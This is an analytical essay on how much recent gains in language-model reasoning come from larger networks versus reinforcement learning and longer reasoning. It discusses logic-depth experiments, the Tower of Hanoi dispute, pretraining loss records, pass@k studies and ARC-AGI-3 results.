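Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on logic problems. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied knowledge graphs.) In each problem, the model had to decide which of four statements followed from a set of facts and rules. It could write out its reasoning up to its output limit, so this was not a test of a single pass. Versions trained on proofs up to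 12 or 14 levels deep still did well on somewhat deeper proofs, but scored close to chance at about three times their training depth.

Accumulated slips could account for part of this decline. If a model gets 90% of proofs right at one depth and its errors build up evenly, it should get about 73% right at three times that depth, far above the 25% expected from guessing. But a conclusion may depend on several premises that each need their own proof, so the number of steps can grow much faster than the depth. The published scores do not show how much of the decline comes from slips and how much from the lack of a general procedure.

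Training on deeper proofs extended the range roughly in proportion. For the simplest logic, which had only if-then rules, doubling the depth about doubled the training needed to reach 90% accuracy. For the richest, which also had "and", "or", "not" and "for all", it multiplied the training by about six. Wang and colleagues conclude that the architecture does not prevent long reasoning, and that better training and data could extend it. This seems right but incomplete, because the result also fits a moderate distribution view. The model handled proofs much deeper than its training examples, but the depth at which it failed still depended on how deep those examples were.

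### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known debate about long problems began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested models that reason at length, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. They reported that every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough.

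In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 to the third peg, move the largest, and move the n − 1 on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

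The models solved the small versions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at around eight disks. More surprisingly, they began to use fewer reasoning tokens near that point, although they had plenty left. They also did no better when the instructions included a correct procedure, which suggests that they had more trouble carrying out the steps than finding them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One objection is clearly correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to such cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee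 and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs.

The objection about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens per move, the models' allowance of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13. Yet most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and argues instead that models stop before reaching the limit, citing an output that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but not those in which a model makes an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues replied to critics that with eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with 30,000 tokens and found no truncated answers, so token limits were not the main cause of failure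 there either.

The word "collapse" may still exaggerate what happened, because small error rates add up over many steps. A model that averages one mistake every 40 moves has a 46% chance of solving a five-disk puzzle without error and a 0.2% chance with eight disks. However, a constant error rate does not explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzles grew, and a careful solver would check its moves and correct its mistakes.

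Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials, almost all of the programs worked. This shows that the models could state the rule for any number of disks, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a textbook exercise and certainly common in training data. A less familiar puzzle would have better tested whether the models could find such a rule themselves.

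The circuit limit has little to do with these mistakes. Choosing the next move takes little computation once the earlier moves are available, so a model that writes out its moves needs no more layers for fifteen disks than for three. The experiment is evidence of how reliably the models of early 2025 carried out a long procedure. It did not compare networks that differed only in size, so it leaves open whether larger ones would have made fewer mistakes.

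## How much recent progress came from larger networks and how much from later training?

The models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi had a good deal of further training after pretraining, so we can't tell from their scores what each stage contributed. Outsiders had little evidence about this until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own record in December. Both records describe the networks before any reinforcement learning, so readers can use them to distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of later training. However, the effect of a network's size is still mixed in with everything else that can improve pretraining.

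### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its internal code. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, the company's researchers call this code a very good test because it has never been public, so the models can't have memorized it from the web.

OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In 2026 its models reached losses below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct next token is 37% at a loss of 0.99, 40% at 0.91, and 47% at 0.76.

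Most of the improvement in pretraining loss came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Standard scaling laws have diminishing returns, so one would expect progress to slow down.

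The models still improved enormously during the slow period. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with nearly the same loss. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes on thezvi that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For a sense of scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the original index and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these figures from his article:

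| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002, so better compression can hardly explain the gain. Scores for Anthropic's models also rose without a drop in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, and all three had a loss of 0.279 (on a different scale from OpenAI's).

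Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by another 27 points. This suggests that pretraining contributed to the gain, but the size of that contribution is unclear because OpenAI also kept improving its later training.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of a much larger base model. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time and did not reason at length before answering. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was ten points higher. That gain is substantial, about half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But o1 scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4o with no reduction in loss.

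The figures suggest that reasoning training was a better use of resources than a larger network when GPT-4.5 was released. They don't show that scaling had stopped working, as many people concluded from that model. Developers can combine the two, and a large base model with the same reasoning training as o3 might have beaten it.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how much can be built on a base model of roughly this quality. According to Mowshowitz, its loss was similar to GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation per answer, scores about 162 on Epoch AI's original index. The two versions of the index differ by several points for some models, so the 25-point gap between 137 and 162 is approximate, but those differences are too small to explain it.

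GPT-4.5 was also not a clean test of size, because it came out two years after GPT-4 and training methods had improved in the meantime. One way to allow for this is to count "effective" computation, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes that efficiency grows fourfold a year in its estimate of how well GPT-4.5 should have performed. At that rate, effective computation would have grown 16-fold in two years even if OpenAI had not enlarged the network.

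### Why the record cannot isolate size

Outsiders can't work out how much size contributed to the fall in loss because OpenAI doesn't publish each model's parameter count, the amount and quality of its training text, or its training method. OpenAI attributes the fast progress of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, and less to AI automating the work. "Research" could mean better data, architecture or training procedures, and the extra computation could have been used for more text or more experiments as well as more parameters.

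Anthropic's figures give a better hint, because the company sells several sizes of model under different names. The mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower loss than the 0.295 of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous top model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes this as part of a wider trend in 2024, in which new mid-sized and small models matched or beat earlier large ones. Google reported the same of its Gemini models.

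The pattern continued in 2026. Opus 5.5 is in a smaller class than Fable 5, which came out three months earlier, but it had a lower loss (0.243 against 0.250) and a higher score (177.4 against 169.9). The larger Fable 5.2 then beat Opus 5.5 on both, with a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4. So a larger model seems to have an advantage over a smaller one of the same generation, but a few months of other improvements can outweigh that advantage. Anthropic may also have used different training text for different sizes.

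Training computation limits how much the networks can have grown. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them much less. At about six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations can train a network of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts network could have more parameters in total, because it uses only some of them for each token. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in ability over the past few years, so much that training computation is now a much poorer guide to ability than loss is.

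### Objections to the measure

Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published record may not correct for this. Suppose a file is split into 1,000 tokens under the old method and 950 under the new one (these counts are invented). At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the file is 910. A later model that uses the new method and has a loss of 0.904 per token has a total of about 859. The later model compresses the file almost 6% better, although its loss per token is less than 1% lower.

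If OpenAI did not correct for the change, pretraining improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the record suggests, and the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 is less striking. The comparisons among GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 should be unaffected, since all four came after the change. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte in future, a measure that does not depend on how text is split into tokens.

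The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because the sample of held-out code is small. Measuring loss on code could also exaggerate recent progress, since it would fall faster than loss on other writing if developers put more code into the training text. Similarly, OpenAI admits that performance on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they were trained on.

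Two other sets of figures suggest that the recent fall is at least partly real. Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's sample with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones that predict this code well. Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026. They fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year, and from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November, or about 0.043 a year, including an unreleased model. The 2026 rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, a much smaller increase than OpenAI's.

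Ability also doesn't rise at a fixed rate as loss falls. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the reduction in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points by itself, but the score rose by only 27, even with further reinforcement learning. Points on an index need not represent equal steps in ability, so the shortfall is limited evidence, but it does count against using loss as a simple substitute for ability.

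METR noticed the same mismatch, estimating that the improvement in OpenAI's loss accelerated 4 to 10 times, with no similar acceleration in the capabilities index. Epoch AI's scores for the leading OpenAI models rose at about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and about 18 points a year from then to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens. Reasoning training may have improved this ability quickly for a while, then more slowly as pretraining progress sped up, so that the index kept rising at about the same pace.

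Kaplan also objects to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits based on loss. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. A limit on pretraining might also push companies toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan raises this as a safety concern, but the argument holds only if pretraining and reinforcement learning can partly replace each other.

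### What sped up with reasoning models

Researchers can also look for when progress accelerated and ask what changed at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of ability. For each, it fitted several kinds of curve to earlier releases and checked how well the curves predicted later ones.

Three measures had clearly accelerated: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest predicted all three best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

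The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. If progress has been slower elsewhere, later training has improved models' reasoning mainly in areas with reliable feedback.

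The timing of recent progress doesn't show how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning, because companies began to use more of both within a few months of each other. The two also depend on each other, because a model gets more from a long chain of thought once training has taught it to use one.

Anthropic's progress sped up later than OpenAI's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarizes a report on Anthropic by METR, which had access to internal information. METR estimates that the abilities of Anthropic's models have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

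Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much larger networks contributed, because AI systems could have helped Anthropic find better training methods, better data or ways to train larger networks.

Outside commentators have proposed two other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may just be the effect of large-scale reasoning training arriving a year later than at OpenAI. In this explanation's favor, nobody credits AI research assistants with the 2024 acceleration, when those assistants were much weaker.

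dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. Leaked information covered by thezvi, in *AI #162*, described Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the jump is real, it may be the best sign in the public data that size still matters, but dprkay had to guess which of METR's unnamed models were Mythos models. All three explanations could be partly right, and the published data are too sparse to divide the credit among them.

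### Counting attempts

The role of later training depends on what reinforcement learning does. If it teaches a model to reason in new ways, the gains from GPT-4o to o3 support the mixed view. If the base model could already reason, but unreliably, the gains fit Pachocki's version of the compression view. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

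Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at each of 100 problems. With one attempt per problem, it solves about two. With 100 attempts per problem, its chance of solving a given problem at least once (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87, so it solves about 87. Now suppose reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. The trained model solves about 30 times as many problems as the base model with one attempt each, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts per problem.

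In practice nobody knows p, so researchers record a number of attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct answer. For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, there are 120 possible groups of three. All three answers are wrong in 56 of them, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models usually caught up and overtook them.

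One test used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Six different reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model enabled a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

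When k is high, a model can get many answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in 1,000. A program that made 1,024 such guesses per problem would have a 64% chance of getting each one right and would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. For most of these problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. The base models also caught up in programming, where a random program almost never passes the tests.

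The study is good evidence that the reinforcement learning of early 2025 mostly made models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. That reliability is still valuable, because someone with 1,024 different answers to a problem needs a way to find the right one, and outside mathematics and programming there is often no automatic check. Even with a check, raising a model's success rate from 2% to 60% reduces the average number of attempts needed from 50 to fewer than two.

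### Evidence for new skills

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that such experiments had stopped too early and covered too few kinds of problem. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. A reference model limits how far training can move the network, so they reset it periodically to let the network keep changing.

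After this training, the model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed at every attempt. It improved most where the original was weakest, especially on logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, the trained model did only slightly better or even worse than the original when both had many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

The result is somewhat weaker because the experiment started with a model already trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, rather than a raw base model. The experiment therefore shows that long reinforcement learning can extend the abilities of a model that already writes out its reasoning, which isn't quite the same as adding reasoning to a model that has none.

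Repeated failure also can't prove that a skill is absent. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of the first 256. And because a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, it would eventually write any solution if given unlimited attempts. A claim that a skill is "latent in the base model" therefore needs to include how many attempts the skill takes to appear. A skill is present in a useful sense if it appears once in 50 attempts, but not if it would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

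In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by inventing functions that change strings of letters and giving them meaningless names, so a model could not have learned them in pretraining. For example, if one function reverses a string and another writes it twice, applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba". They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each function separately, then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two functions.

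The model learned to combine functions. It could then handle combinations of three or more, which it had not practiced, and combine functions that had not appeared together in this training. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor ordinary training on correct worked answers to the two-function problems produced this ability. On the harder combinations, the trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

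This is the clearest of these experiments because the researchers knew what the model had seen. It suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, provided the training problems require it to. But the model had to learn the individual functions first. Yuan and colleagues suggest that studies find only gains in reliability when they test on problems the base model can already solve with enough attempts. This explanation would reconcile most of the results, but it leaves open how often training commercial models produces new combinations of skills.

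### Does later training need a large base?

Size could still matter indirectly, if reinforcement learning works better on a larger network. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 offers a rough comparison. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model of 671 billion parameters, and the resulting model solved 71% of the 2024 AIME problems on one attempt. A Qwen base model of 32 billion parameters reached 47% after a similar procedure.

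When DeepSeek instead trained the smaller model on solutions produced with the larger one's help, it reached about 73%. So a network of 32 billion parameters was large enough to learn the skill, but did not learn it through its own attempts. A larger base model may be most useful for discovering solutions, which smaller ones can then imitate. But this comparison doesn't isolate size either, because the two base models came from different companies and had different training data, and the larger one uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

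### Written reasoning far from the training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether written reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to perform operations on strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and another shifted the letters' positions, moving any pushed off one end of the string to the other. The networks learned to write the result of each operation before giving the final answer.

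The networks were always right on combinations of operations like those in training and almost always wrong on new combinations. Accuracy also fell sharply when the strings or the chains of operations were longer or shorter than in training, or when the researchers changed the format of the question. The steps often looked fluent even when they were wrong.

Some answers were right despite wrong steps. Moving each letter of ABCD 13 places forward in the alphabet gives NOPQ, and then moving the first letter to the end gives OPQN. Doing these steps in reverse order gives BCDA and then OPQN again. A network can therefore do the steps in the wrong order and still get the right answer, so a score based only on final answers would overstate how well it had followed the instructions.

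A small amount of further training on the new combinations fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues think this training widened the range of data familiar to the model but did not produce general reasoning. They conclude that chain of thought works by reproducing patterns from the training distribution and becomes fragile outside it.

That seems right for these networks, which were trained on only a few operations in a few combinations. Similar gaps in coverage made Redhardt and colleagues' networks fail too. These networks also had no language pretraining or reinforcement learning, so their results are little evidence of what a large model gains from either. Yuan and colleagues started with a broadly trained network and rewarded it for correct answers, and it learned to solve longer combinations than it had practiced by writing out the steps. Nobody has yet run both experiments on the same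 tasks with networks of several sizes, which would show whether the broad pretraining, the rewards or the extra parameters made the difference.

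## Can current systems solve problems absent from their training data?

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they look for problems whose solutions are very unlikely to have been in its training data, either because someone kept the problems secret or because nobody had solved them. The best systems of 2026 do very well on both kinds. People now disagree about how new these problems were and how much of the success is due to the network itself.

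### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released the first ARC puzzles, colored grids with hidden rules, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but requires more steps, so people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that base models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026, after years of growth in model size. Scores rose only when companies added long reasoning.

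OpenAI's o3 made the first big jump on the ARC-AGI tests in 2024. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. But OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. By November 2026 the best scores were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols.

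To check that the games differed enough, the designers used a test that resembles the compression argument. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 secret, 55 of them for testing commercial models. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

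### How the scoring works

A model earns a score for each level it completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. A model that beats the baseline gets extra credit, with the ratio capped at 1.15 before squaring.

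Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failure to learn.

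Inefficiency alone can't explain scores below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the median number of actions humans take on a level. The score squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that finished every level just inside this limit would score about (1/5)², or 4%. A model that scores below 1% must have left most of the work unfinished.

A typical person would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Ten people try each game, and the human baseline for a level is the upper-median performer among those who finish it, for example the third best of five. ARC Prize accepts a game if at least two people complete it, so "humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at 48% on the public games.

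### From less than 1% to 79%

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%, when the test came out. The scores below are for the secret games, and each of the two columns is for a different harness, the software around a model.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
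| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for Fable 5.2 come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* on the blog thezvi, which also quotes ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The models' failures also changed. In the spring, ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure in which a model correctly saw what one action did but drew a false theory of the whole game from it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always worked out the basic mechanics but then failed to turn them into a long enough plan, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

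### What the adapted harness preserves

ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its harness simple, because people can build knowledge of a test into a harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

OpenAI complained instead about the official harness, which in July deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid, but a single level can take 50 actions.

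OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one action to the next and the software summarized the record when it grew too long, instead of cutting it off (compaction). The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The standard one let a model carry forward the notes it wrote. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and used compaction. At maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its 99.9% score came from a slightly lower reasoning setting. That run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

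Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. But the title goes too far in crediting only the harness. The adapted harness supplies memory, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies strategies for the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3% on easier games. The rest of the improvement must have come from the model.

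The adapted score seems the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since a human player also remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and it also measures how well a model writes notes for itself. Constantin is right that people should not have compared Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's standard score of 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

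### Rules written as symbols

Astra took notes on the games in its own shorthand. In one game, it recorded the current level, the direction a central hub faced and the lengths of several moving parts in a note that began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". It then listed what each control did to them. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models, in which logical rules represent the game's mechanics.

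Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections. Such equations are useful because they cover cases the player has not seen. If a mirror runs down the middle of a grid whose columns are numbered 0 to 63, an object in column x is reflected in column 63 − x. A player who has only seen objects in columns 10 and 20 can use this equation to predict that an object in column 41 will be reflected in column 22.

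Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks need rules over variables, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he calls Astra's notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating". This seems partly justified, because the system does appear to solve these games by writing down symbols and manipulating them, which is closer to his account of thinking than to pure association. But the notes also partly support his opponents, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody programmed the shorthand in, and a trained network produced it when it was useful. The notes are much stronger evidence that general reasoning uses symbols than that developers have to build them in.

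Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also cautions that the test uses closed environments and that a saturated benchmark does not prove artificial general intelligence, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The foundation has always described its tests as measures of what people can do that AI still can't, so a perfect score means that this test no longer detects a gap.

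Still, the result should count as some evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems. In March, ARC Prize wrote that models' reasoning remained tied to their knowledge of a domain and to training on specific tasks. It built games with secret, deliberately unfamiliar mechanics and fixed the scoring rule before the best models attempted them. The models passed within six months. Supporters of the distribution view do not usually commit to a test in advance, as ARC Prize did here.

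### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

A developer can prepare a model for a secret test without seeing the test. For the older ARC puzzles, a company could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model would have seen so many of the likely puzzles that few of the secret ones would be new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the color that each number stands for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

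ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for, because its public games are a poor guide to the secret ones. But developers could have trained every model since Opus 5 on invented games in the same format. The best outside check is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on the previous Opus by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

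Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data for that genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that the older Opus had also beaten the new one on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Opus 5 seems to have improved at unfamiliar games in general, and to have improved more at games like ARC's. Nobody has published the same comparison for Astra.

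Astra's success would still be meaningful if it had practiced on similar games. A model that has played a million invented games may have learned how to explore, which is a general skill, and the human testers had presumably played games before too. However, practice would undermine the efficiency comparison with people. Astra took 51.7% fewer actions than people on average, but if it had seen far more games of this type than any tester, some of that lead came from experience rather than quicker learning.

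### A hint about size

The scores of Anthropic's small, medium and large models roughly indicate how much size contributes. This table also includes a smaller model from the company Thinking Machines. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state which harness produced them, though Fable 5.2's score matches its result on the adapted harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
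|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (large) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Haiku, the small Claude model, scores less than ten points below Sonnet, the large one, on the oldest test, but makes almost no progress on the newest. The squaring used in scoring exaggerates the difference, but even if both models had finished every level at a steady pace, Haiku would have needed about six times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with about 1.2 times for Sonnet.

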